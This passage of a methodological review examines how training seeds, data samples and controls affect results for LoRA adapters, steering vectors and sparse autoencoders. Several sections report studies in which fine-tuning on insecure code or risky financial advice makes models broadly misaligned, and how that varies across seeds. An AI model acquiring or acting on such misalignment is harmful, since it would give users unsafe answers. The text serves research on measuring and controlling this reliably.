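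This explanation fits greedy decoding, where a small shift in preference flips every nearly tied answer. Logic also made up only 8.7% of the reasoning examples, so the training data may not have fixed the dividing line very firmly.

The language of the reasoning was different because every example trained it directly. An adapter that reasoned in English would have had a high training loss on nearly every token, so all three unsurprisingly learned to write Greek. But 1.00 is also the maximum score, so it can hide small differences.

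The length of the reasoning has no such ceiling, and the researchers consider it better evidence of stability. The median was between 132 and 152 words across the three runs. Relative to the mean, length varied slightly more than accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 7% compared with 6%. Length looks stable because training changed it so much. The original model used a median of 1,010 words, so a range of 20 words is small by comparison. The 7.7-point range in accuracy, however, is larger than the biggest accuracy difference between single runs, 6.3 points.

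Not every habit was stable by this standard. The instructions always asked for a particular final line, but the share of answers without it ranged from 3% to 41%.

Comparing many adapters did reveal one accuracy effect. Six adapters trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that also had a second phase of training on ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. The reasoning-only adapter scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairs (p = 0.0008). However, the adapters came from earlier experiments, and the versions of the training data were not balanced between the groups. Controlling for this raised the p-value to 0.125, mainly because few comparable runs remained. With another model, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, the adapter with the second phase scored higher, but that comparison had only one run of each kind.

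### A smaller spread after a dozen training steps

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) found much less variation. Its method improves a model's mathematics without using correct answers. A 4-billion-parameter model solves each problem 32 times, and the researchers treat its most common final answer as the probable solution. A frozen copy of the model receives one attempt that reached this answer. The researchers then train a rank-64 adapter to match the copy's token probabilities without access to that attempt.

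One study tested a model on 83 competition problems, sampling 32 answers per problem at temperature 0.6. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 76.4%, 75.7% and 75.8% in three independent training runs. The study reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across these runs, although the sample formula, which divides by n − 1, gives 0.4. One fixed adapter tested with three sampling seeds scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 76.7%, a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

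On a harder set of 30 problems, four training runs scored 44.6%, 46.0%, 46.2% and 42.6%. The standard deviation was 1.7 points between these runs and 1.2 points between sampling seeds. Scores therefore varied slightly more between training seeds than between sampling seeds on both sets, although Gkountouras and colleagues reasonably say the two are of the same order.

Some of the measured variation between adapters is sampling noise, because each adapter was scored on a new random sample of answers. Subtracting the sampling variance on the harder set leaves a standard deviation of a little over one point between adapters. With one answer per problem instead of 32, sampling noise would be about 5.7 times as large, or 4 to 7 points on those 30 problems, and would account for most of the measured variation between the same adapters.

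Three runs also give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points for the Greek adapters' estimate of 4.4, and 0.2 to 2.4 points for the estimate of 0.4 on the 83 problems. The improvement of nearly ten points is still far larger than the differences between these runs.

Training length may explain part of the contrast with the Greek study. The Greek adapters trained for about 1,850 steps, whereas the self-distillation adapters trained for about a dozen steps on the 83 problems, which gave them little chance to diverge. The mathematics test also used those same problems, so it measured the behaviour that the training targeted most directly.

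### A spread that came from the learning rate

Long training doesn't necessarily produce a large spread between seeds. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, using 15 seeds for each method and 1,818 steps per run. The models chose the label with the higher score, so the results contain no sampling noise.

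The researchers first used conventional learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning, and its accuracy varied much more. Ten of the 15 adapters scored below 83.9%, the score of the worst fully fine-tuned model. The lowest adapter scored 77.7%, so anyone who had trained only that adapter would have concluded that LoRA was almost seven points worse than full fine-tuning.

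They then searched for better learning rates, trying six for each method with five seeds per rate, and repeated the comparison with 15 seeds. For both methods, the best rate was a quarter of the conventional one:

| Learning rate | LoRA: mean accuracy | LoRA: standard deviation | Full fine-tuning: mean accuracy | Full fine-tuning: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 82.6% | 2.0 | 84.6% | 0.4 |
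| Chosen by search | 84.4% | 0.7 | 84.1% | 0.6 |

The new rates closed the gap in accuracy and removed most of LoRA's variation. The standard error from sampling 1,709 prompts was about 0.9 points. Before the search, the training seed therefore mattered about twice as much as the choice of prompts, and somewhat less afterwards.

I think this is the best evidence that part of the spread in other adapter studies could come from poor settings, as it did in some of the older BERT experiments. The Greek adapters used the same conventional learning rate, 0.0002, although learning rates aren't directly comparable between models with different LoRA scaling. Retraining them at a lower rate would show whether unstable training caused the seed 43 result.

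The safety study's search covered only one of the two model types, an encoder, which reads a whole prompt at once and can't write text. On the matching decoder, which generates text like a chatbot, LoRA's standard deviation at the conventional rate was 1.8 to 2.0 points when the training target was only the label. The researchers also trained decoders to write a reason after the label, but dropped one seed from that comparison because too many of its outputs ran into the length limit. They had set the exclusion rule in advance, so the comparison is fair, but the excluded run is still evidence about how often training goes wrong.

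Fixing the training seed doesn't guarantee an identical adapter either. Alderete and colleagues warn that rerunning their training with the same seed may not reproduce their numbers exactly.

### Four seeds of emergent misalignment

Accuracy is a poor guide to side effects, so the most relevant evidence comes from measuring misalignment directly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. With four training seeds, rank-32 LoRA adapters made the chat version give misaligned answers 3.41% of the time. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave a rate of 0.34%, and every full fine-tuning run stayed near zero. LoRA also produced more misaligned answers in the base version, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, at 1.84% compared with 0.06% for full fine-tuning.

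Control adapters trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. In the chat version, adapters trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.31 points more often, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 6.28. If each of the four adapters gave 800 answers and all the answers were independent, the interval would be about ±0.6 points. The published interval is about four times as wide, so something other than sampling noise must account for most of its width.

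This variation could come from differences between the adapters, between the eight test questions, or both. If it came entirely from the adapters, their misalignment rates would have a standard deviation of nearly 3 points around a mean of 3.4. Some adapters would then rarely give misaligned answers, while others would give them twice as often as the average.

Another result points to real differences between seeds. In a follow-up experiment, Drake and Eberstadt needed misaligned answers from each trained model, but one training seed produced only one among 251 coherent prose answers, so they had to leave that seed out. At a rate of 3.4%, 251 answers would contain about nine misaligned ones, and independent sampling would produce one or none only about 0.2% of the time. The answers aren't fully independent because they come from a few repeated questions, but chance in sampling is still an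 unlikely explanation.

The adapters looked more alike internally. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, then measured how far each adapter moved the model along it. Across five seeds, adapters trained on insecure code moved the chat version by 7.9 ± 1.2 units, a spread of about 15% of the average shift, compared with 0.4 ± 1.2 units for secure code.

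The rate of a rare behaviour can vary much more than the underlying push. In the earlier two-token choice at temperature 1, with a starting margin of −7, a push of 3 raises the probability of the unwanted token to 1.8%, and a push of 4 raises it to 4.7%. The second push is a third larger but makes the token 2.6 times as likely. Something similar may happen when models generate whole answers using adapters with fairly similar internal shifts, although nobody has shown that it explains these rates.

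A different experiment in the same study produced a large and consistent effect. The researchers fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice and steered its activations away from the misaligned direction during training. Such steering is usually meant to prevent misalignment, but here the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points for each of three training seeds. So broad misalignment isn't always sensitive to the seed, at least under full fine-tuning on openly harmful data.

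One apparent finding also disappeared with more seeds. In the first run, full fine-tuning on insecure code seemed to move the model further against the misaligned direction than full fine-tuning on secure code did, with a difference in cosine similarity of −0.05. Over four seeds, the difference averaged −0.008 ± 0.032, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### The seed of the base model

Adapters trained on one base model all inherit the same pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested how much that matters by varying the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds separately. To make hundreds of pretraining runs practical, they used a tiny model with six layers, 128-dimensional activations and about 1.6 million weights. They fine-tuned the whole model instead of training adapters.

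The models learned about 5,175 cities from statements such as the distance between two of them, without seeing the cities' coordinates. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to calculate an angle from four cities. Each training example used only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups. Across 278 pretraining seeds, accuracy on this test ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had finished pretraining with similar losses. Median accuracy on new unmixed examples was 89%, and many models that did well on those failed on the mixed ones.

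To separate the two seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned the same pretrained models repeatedly with the examples in different orders:

| Pretrained models | Fine-tuning seeds for each | Variance due to the pretraining seed | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, chosen to cover good and bad results | 14 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 43, chosen at random | 10 | 73.6% | 26.4% |

The second row is the fairer estimate, because deliberately choosing very different pretrained models inflates their share of the variance. In the second row's sample, the standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points between pretrained models and 2.1 between fine-tuning seeds. The remaining variance comes mostly from the fine-tuning seed, but these seeds changed only the order of the data. An adapter's random initial weights would add further variation.

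The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. When the researchers combined the initial weights of ten models with one another's data orders, neither predicted the result on its own. The model with the best original score averaged only 15% when its initial weights were combined with other data orders.

Results from larger models agree in part. Pythia-410M is a public language model with ten versions that differ only in the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned each on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. With one fixed fine-tuning seed, accuracy ranged from 30% to 54% across the versions. Two of the weaker versions averaged 27.8% and 37.0% over four fine-tuning seeds, close to their single-run scores of 30% and 39%.

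*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. These biases varied somewhat across three fine-tuning seeds, but models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

A small spread between adapters may hold for only one base model, and repeating an experiment on another model can change the result a great deal. Low-rank adapters trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B misaligned, but misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions was at or below about 2% at every rank tested. There was only one training run per rank.

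### Outcomes that fall into two groups

A mean and standard deviation describe adapters well if most of them are near the mean. They can mislead if a recipe produces a behaviour in some runs and not in others. Suppose a share π of runs acquires the behaviour and shows it at rate h, while the rest show it at rate l. Then

mean = πh + (1 − π)l

standard deviation = (h − l) √(π(1 − π))

If half the adapters are misaligned 40% of the time and half never are, the mean is 20% and the standard deviation is 20 points, though no adapter has a rate near 20%. A report of "20% ± 20" would also fit a recipe whose adapters have rates spread smoothly over a wide range, in which case someone training a new adapter could get an intermediate rate.

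A few runs can easily miss such a split. If the two groups are equally likely, three adapters will all fall into the same group 25% of the time. The researcher would then see hardly any spread and report either a reliable effect or no effect.

The Greek scores may fall into two groups. Two runs scored about 76 and one scored 68.7, so every run is at least 2.4 points from the mean of 73.8. The researchers suggest that roughly one run in three may fail this way. But one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from 1% to 91%, and three scores are too few to show whether there are two groups.

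Yang and Park's small models show how borderline cases arise. They treated a score above 20.5% as evidence that a model could generalize from one kind of example to the other. These are the results for the seven pretrained models, each with 14 fine-tuning seeds:

| Type of pretrained model | Lowest score | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Good | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
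| Borderline 1 | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
| Borderline 2 | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Borderline 3 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| Bad 1 | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Bad 2 | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The fine-tuning seed determined which side of the threshold a run fell on only for the three borderline models. Someone who studied just one of the other four models would conclude that the seed never matters, while someone who studied just a borderline model could conclude the opposite.

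The threshold can also create groups that aren't really there. If misalignment rates vary smoothly from 3% to 9%, a rule that labels a model dangerous above 6% will split the adapters into two classes, even though some on opposite sides have almost identical rates. Reporting every adapter's score shows whether there is a real gap and requires no extra experiments.

A real gap could arise because training can reach two solutions that fit the data about equally well. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that an adapter can learn to write insecure code through a skill specific to code or by strengthening a general tendency towards misalignment. If the solution it learns depends on small differences early in training, the seed could determine whether broad misalignment appears. Their results don't establish this, because the results are equally consistent with a smooth spread of misalignment rates.

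### Behaviours that seem sensitive to the seed

Behaviour that every training example requires seems fairly stable across training seeds. The Greek adapters all reasoned in Greek, and the self-distilled adapters improved by similar amounts on their training problems. The training seed appears to matter more for behaviour that the data do not determine or that depends on a close decision, such as how readily a model calls a statement "unknown", whether it follows a formatting instruction, and perhaps how often it gives rare misaligned answers. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' argument about underspecified training.

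The pattern has exceptions. Prompt-safety accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points at a poor learning rate, although the training targeted it directly. Steering during training on bad medical advice had a large, consistent effect, although the test questions weren't about medicine. The strength of the training signal and the quality of the settings may matter as much as whether the data specify the behaviour.

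The evidence is also limited. The Greek and self-distillation studies used three or four adapters in their main comparisons. The safety study used 15, but it used small models and measured variation in accuracy, not side effects. For emergent misalignment from insecure code, the best evidence here is four seeds on one 32-billion-parameter model, with an interval that gives only a rough idea of the spread between adapters. A direct comparison would require training perhaps ten adapters on the same data and sampling each one many times on the same questions.

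Many claims still rest on one training run, as Haseeb and Tahir's do. Alderete and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of ways to adapt 20 families of models to patent classification used a single seed. Drake and Eberstadt clearly mark which of their own results have only one, and these include the effect of LoRA rank on misalignment:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
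| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

The rate falls at every step, which would happen one time in 24 if rank made no difference. But neighbouring ranks differ by only 2.3 to 3.8 points, and adapters of the same rank may differ by that much because of their seeds. The rank-32 run in this table had a rate of 5.1%, while the four-seed average for rank-32 adapters was 3.4%. The general decline is therefore more believable than the exact rate at any one rank.

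## Whether a steering vector depends on the examples and seed that produced it

Researchers compute many steering vectors by averaging and subtracting activations, which involves no training seed. Repeating the calculation on the same activations gives the same vector, apart from rounding, but a different random sample of examples can give a different vector.

### How far an average moves

Suppose each contrast pair gives one difference between activations, scaled to length 1, and the steering vector is the average of n of these. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the differences from two separate pairs. Averaging preserves the part that the differences share, which has a squared length of c, and shrinks the rest to about (1 − c)/n. If two researchers each collect their own n pairs, the cosine similarity between their vectors will therefore be roughly

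nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

| Similarity between differences (c) | 12 pairs | 72 pairs | 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A few hundred pairs are enough for a stable vector unless the differences have almost nothing in common. The formula assumes both researchers draw their pairs from the same source. A different source can change the vector much more, as with the medical vectors made from answers written at different temperatures.

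Researchers find other vectors by optimization, starting with a vector, often a random one, and adjusting it step by step until the target answers become more likely. The result can depend on the starting values and the order of the examples, as with an adapter. If the problem has a single best solution and the optimization reaches it, the seed hardly matters. But with a hundred or so examples and thousands of numbers in the vector, many directions may fit the examples equally well, which is a smaller-scale version of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

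### Five subsets of 24 examples

SteerScope, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has the widest comparison of how methods depend on their examples. For each of 50 concepts, they made every intervention five times, each time from a different subset of 24 labelled answers, and tested each version on the same 20 prompts. They chose each method's strength beforehand, using all 144 answers per concept, and kept it fixed for all five subsets.

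A judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. For concept c and subset s, the gain G(c, s) is the average overall score with the intervention minus the average at strength zero, calculated separately for each subset seed. The sample sensitivity is

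S = (1/50) Σ_c SD_s[G(c, s)]

The researchers calculated the standard deviation over the five subsets for each concept, then averaged these standard deviations over the concepts. They sampled at temperature 1 in the rest of the benchmark but used greedy decoding for this test so that sampling noise would not add to the spread.

These are some of the results on Gemma-2-2B-it, a model with 2 billion parameters:

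| Method | Mean gain | Sample sensitivity | Sensitivity divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.785 | 0.000 | 0 |
| A-PSR (learned directions at every layer) | 0.628 | 0.119 | 0.2 |
| LoReFT (learned low-rank change to activations) | 0.534 | 0.124 | 0.2 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.392 | 0.100 | 0.3 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.6 |
| SSV (one learned vector) | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.9 |
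| Difference of means | 0.027 | 0.039 | 1.5 |

Difference-of-means vectors have the lowest sensitivity of the methods in this table that use examples, but they also have almost no effect. Relative to their gain, they depend most on the subset. If their true gain were the same for every concept, about a quarter of individual vectors would lower the score. Vectors built from shuffled labels varied nearly as much, with a sensitivity of 0.034. Yang and colleagues sensibly report the gain next to the sensitivity, because a method that has no effect would otherwise look perfectly reliable.

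Average performance across concepts is much more stable than the performance of any single vector. If the subsets affect each concept independently, a standard deviation of 0.039 per concept becomes about 0.006 for the mean of 50 concepts. A ranking of methods can therefore be reliable even when nobody can predict how well a new vector for one concept will work.

These results describe interventions made from very little data. On the larger Gemma-2-9B-it, the difference of means gained 0.209 from 24 examples and LoRA gained 0.095. But in the benchmark's English-prompt test, which used all 144 examples, LoRA gained 0.690 and the difference of means 0.346. The two tests also differed in prompts and decoding. However, Yang and colleagues compared training-set sizes directly and also found that LoRA needs more data to approach its full effect. More data would probably reduce the sensitivity to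 the examples and seed too. For a simple average, six times as many examples should cut the random error in the vector by a factor of about 2.4.

The sensitivity also excludes the effect of the initial values, because their seed was fixed at 42. This omission matters for LoRA and the learned vectors, but not for a difference of means. If new initial values alone produced as much spread as new examples, and the two effects were independent, the standard deviation for LoRA would rise from 0.10 to 0.14.

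Prompting's score of exactly zero is correct by definition, because prompting uses no training examples. A measured zero would be surprising, because a hosted judge would have to mark 5,000 answers consistently. The researchers may have reused one set of scores, in which case the zero doesn't show that the other methods' figures are free of judge noise.

### Five seeds after a search

Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, checked a more elaborate method with five seeds. They start with the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, as in an ordinary difference of means. They then use topology, the mathematics of shape, to pick out clusters of harmful activations that stay together over a range of distances and have no counterpart among the harmless ones, instead of averaging all the harmful activations. Finally, they subtract nearby harmless activations from each cluster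 and combine the results into one vector.

Their score measures how well a vector separates held-out harmful prompts from harmless ones. They project the activations onto the vector and divide the difference between the two groups' averages by a pooled standard deviation. The gain is this score minus the score of the ordinary difference-of-means vector. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the five seeds gave gains of 0.0082, 0.0077, 0.0075, 0.0127 and 0.0100, with a mean of 0.0092 and a standard deviation of 0.0022. The 95% interval for the mean is 0.0065 to 0.0119. The paper's main results table also lists a best gain of 0.0127, which is the highest of the five.

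The seed could affect which clusters the method selected and which activations it used to build the vector, but the model, settings and train-test split stayed the same. The check therefore shows that the procedure gives similar results when repeated on the same pool of 416 harmful prompts. A new pool could produce a different spread.

The researchers also used the same five seeds both to select the configuration and to support it. They tried many random settings, refined the best ones and ran the leading candidates on these seeds, which were fresh at that point. They discarded any candidate whose mean gain on the seeds was too low, then chose the winner by its effect on the model's answers. A configuration with a poor average on these seeds would never have appeared in the paper, so the interval is probably too optimistic. Testing the final choice on another five seeds would have avoided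 this problem.

The small spread is less impressive because the score has a maximum. Guérand and Nguyen calculate the standard deviation over both groups combined, so the score can't exceed 2 when the groups are equal in size. In their comparison of six models, the ordinary difference of means scored 1.972 on this Llama model, at a neighbouring layer. Even quite different vectors would get similar scores this close to the maximum.

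Separation in the activations also doesn't show how a vector affects behaviour. Guérand and Nguyen describe their vector as nudging the model towards refusal, but in the one behavioural test they report, the share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe rose from 51.0% to 69.2%. They treat this as evidence that steering works. The five-seed check covered only the activations, so it doesn't show whether the rise would recur with another seed.

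### Features that another autoencoder may not find

Researchers can also take a steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions, called features, seem to correspond to recognizable concepts, and researchers can steer the model by adding one to its activations.

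SteerScope includes two versions of this method. The first takes a feature associated with the concept from a public autoencoder. It uses no labelled examples, so its sensitivity was zero. The second uses the examples to find the feature that best distinguishes answers with the concept from answers without it. On the 2-billion-parameter model, its mean gain was only 0.009, but its sensitivity was 0.090, more than twice that of the difference of means. Its sensitivity was probably higher because a new subset of examples can lead to a completely different feature but moves an average only slightly.

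The zero for the first version applies only to that autoencoder, which came from a single training run with one seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the seed for the initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and several types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, depended more on the seed than an older type trained with a penalty on total feature activity.

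An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), seems to conflict with this. It reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, although it compared only two seeds. But two autoencoders can rebuild activations equally well from different features, just as two adapters can reach the same training loss and behave differently elsewhere. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise distinguishes how well an autoencoder functions from whether its features are reproducible.

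The 30% figure may exaggerate the problem for steering. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording. A researcher who picks a feature for its strong effect therefore has a better than 30% chance of finding it again, but can only be sure by checking a second autoencoder.

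Gerasimov and colleagues also found that several unstable features together can cover a small region of activation space that every autoencoder finds but divides differently, so these features are not simply noise. For example, one autoencoder might represent a plane with arrows pointing north and east, and another with arrows pointing north-east and south-east. Both pairs cover the same plane, but no arrow in one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any arrow in the other. A steering vector made from one arrow would therefore depend on the seed, even though the plane doesn't.

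Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tested a related method with a second seed. They trained an autoencoder with only 16 features to split a steering vector into parts with clearer meanings, using differences between activations instead of the activations themselves. One vector came from contrasting medical texts with general instructions, and another from contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones. Language models then described what each part did and voted on which parts to keep.

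The second seed gave broadly similar concepts. The medical parts again covered cell signalling, disease, treatment and research, while the unsafe parts again included hacking, explosives and manipulation. But the number of parts that survived the vote changed in six of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer:

| Dataset, model and layer | Parts kept, first seed | Parts kept, second seed | Consistency of parts, first seed | Consistency of parts, second seed |
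|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen, 13 | 4 | 6 | 0.331 | 0.307 |
| Medical, Qwen, 20 | 4 | 6 | 0.329 | 0.348 |
| Medical, Llama, 15 | 2 | 3 | 0.455 | 0.358 |
| Medical, Llama, 23 | 4 | 4 | 0.406 | 0.408 |
| Unsafe, Qwen, 13 | 7 | 5 | 0.438 | 0.574 |
| Unsafe, Qwen, 20 | 5 | 8 | 0.423 | 0.398 |
| Unsafe, Llama, 15 | 6 | 6 | 0.551 | 0.477 |
| Unsafe, Llama, 23 | 4 | 5 | 0.291 | 0.300 |

The consistency score measures how similar the concepts a vector introduces are across 128 instructions. Between seeds, this score changed by an average of 0.008 for the ordinary difference of means and 0.048 for the average of the parts. The seed changed which of the two was more consistent in one of the eight cases, unsafe answers at layer 13 of Qwen. The difference of means scored 0.504 and 0.505 with the two seeds, while the average of the parts was lower with the first seed and higher with the second.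 In the other seven cases, the parts were more consistent with both seeds.

Some of this variation may come from the language models that described and selected the parts, because the researchers ran them at their default temperatures. Training one autoencoder and repeating only the description and selection would show how much. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't unique and depends on the autoencoder's initial weights, the data sample and the number of features.

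### Prompts pushed the wrong way

Even if repeated extractions from many examples gave vectors with almost the same average effect, those vectors could still push the model away from the intended behaviour on a large minority of prompts.

Guérand and Nguyen's argument for using clusters explains one way this can happen. If the examples behind a vector fall into several groups, the difference of means is a weighted average of the groups' own directions, and it may suit some of them badly. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, and that a vector's effect on a prompt is the dot product of the vector with the prompt's own contrast:

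| Group | Share of prompts | Own contrast | Effect of the averaged vector (1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | (1, 2) | +2.6 |
| Second | 30% | (1, −2) | −0.6 |

The average effect is +1.64, but the vector pushes 30% of the prompts the wrong way. Extracting it again from 250 new examples would barely change it. Prompts of the kind it pushes the wrong way would usually make up between 27% and 33% of the new sample, and the average effect would stay between about 1.5 and 1.7. Almost every new vector would fail on the same 30% of prompts. Collecting more examples would make the researcher more certain of the direction, but it wouldn't make the vector work on those prompts.

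SteerScope's sensitivity measure can't detect this problem, because it averages each concept's gain over 20 prompts before comparing the subsets. Accuracy can also fail to reveal it. In the main medical experiment, accuracy barely changed because the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers were almost equal.

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering in older chat models by measuring logit differences. For some behaviours, steering shifted the logit difference in the wrong direction on nearly half of the prompts, even when the prompts came from the same source as the extraction examples. Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour and could depend, for example, on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B.

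Braun found two useful predictors of how reliably a behaviour can be steered, both of which researchers can calculate before steering. The first is the similarity between the activation differences of individual contrast pairs, the quantity c in the formula above. Behaviours with higher similarity were easier to steer reliably. In the example with two groups, c is only 0.33. Two vectors from 250 pairs each would still have a similarity of 0.99, but a researcher could tell from the low c that the pairs disagree.

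The second predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. If the two sets overlap a lot, moving an activation along that direction is a poor way to turn one kind of example into the other. Both predictors compare whole behaviours, so they can indicate that a vector is likely to fail on many prompts, but a researcher has to measure the change on each prompt to find out which ones.

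Testing several vectors on the same prompts would show whether the failures come from the extraction sample. If each vector moves different prompts the wrong way, a larger sample should help. If the same prompts fail with every vector, the behaviour probably needs more than one direction. Braun's results suggest the second explanation for many behaviours. Vectors made from differently worded prompts pointed in noticeably different directions, yet worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

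## Whether a stable effect is due to the intervention's content

Suppose researchers train five adapters with different seeds, test them at four temperatures and find nearly the same effect every time. The cause could still be something other than what the researchers meant to teach. New seeds change the initial weights and the order of the examples, but not the examples themselves, so a flaw in the data affects every run in the same way.

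### A result that depended on answer length

Rao and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied whether a misaligned model can be repaired. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three consecutive rounds, using risky, safe, then risky financial advice in one version and safe, risky, then safe advice in the other. They did this with both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter, using 6,000 questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. During training they repeatedly ran the usual misalignment test of 400 answers.

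At first, misalignment seemed very shallow. Risky advice made the model misaligned, but about 40 safe examples, less than 1% of the data, sharply reduced the rate of misalignment. Another round of risky advice then did not make the repaired model misaligned again.

The researchers later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They made each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart, without changing its meaning, and repeated the training. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, although they also describe the new graph as showing a trend of realignment. The clearer change is that the repaired model could now become misaligned again.

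Neither more seeds nor a temperature sweep would have exposed the problem, because the safe answers would have been longer in every run. The researchers found it only by looking at the data and changing them.

The study used one base model, concentrated on one dataset and reports no repeated training seeds, so some of the difference between the two experiments could be ordinary variation between adapters. It also doesn't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 of them may simply provide more training than 40 short ones.

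### Matched data for adapters

The usual test of whether the training data's content matters is to train control adapters on matched harmless data. The controls should use the same questions, number of examples, answer lengths, format, rank and learning rate, so that only the harmfulness of the answers differs. The misalignment rate of the harmful-data adapters minus that of the controls then estimates the effect of the content. According to Rao and colleagues, matched controls did not become broadly misaligned in the original demonstration of emergent misalignment from insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt also used adapters trained on secure code as controls.

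A control only accounts for the differences that researchers thought to match. The safe and risky financial answers responded to the same questions but differed in length, and anyone who hadn't checked the length would have thought they were carefully matched.

The controls also need as many training seeds as the adapters they are compared with, because their results vary between seeds too. Suppose both kinds of adapter vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five harmful-data adapters and one control, the standard error of the difference is √(25/5 + 25/1), or 5.5 points. Training three of each takes the same number of runs and reduces the standard error to 4.1 points. Training five of each reduces it to 3.2 points.

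### Random directions for steering vectors

The simplest control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same norm (length). A large shift in the activations can disturb a model whatever its direction, and this control shows how much behaviour changes from the size of the shift alone.

Some researchers also make the random direction orthogonal (at a right angle) to the real vector. This makes little difference, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is already nearly orthogonal to any fixed one. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. In *SteerCheck*, an audit of steering experiments, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the same value for 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B.

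Equal norm doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, because a model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p′_i)

where p_i is the probability of token i without steering and p′_i is its probability with steering. The KL divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. A control matched in this way is harder to beat than one matched only on norm, because it can't fail just by being too weak.

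*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used both kinds of matching and shuffled labels as controls, on four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each test question offered two answers. Averaged over 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering setting, the real vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while all three controls averaged close to zero. This is good evidence that the content of those vectors mattered, at least for multiple-choice questions.

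Random directions sometimes have larger effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model to change the share of events in its stories that altered relationships between characters. At the two highest strengths, the real vector moved this share up or down as intended. But a random vector of the same size, orthogonal to the real one, also lowered the share by several percentage points. Without that control, someone might have attributed the whole fall under negative steering to the real vector's content.

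Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that a Llama model responded selectively to the steering vector for its task, while a Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. The two models were doing different tasks, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. The vectors were also very large, with norms 26 times the typical change in activations that the task itself produced in Llama and 77 times in Qwen.

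### Ranking the real vector among random ones

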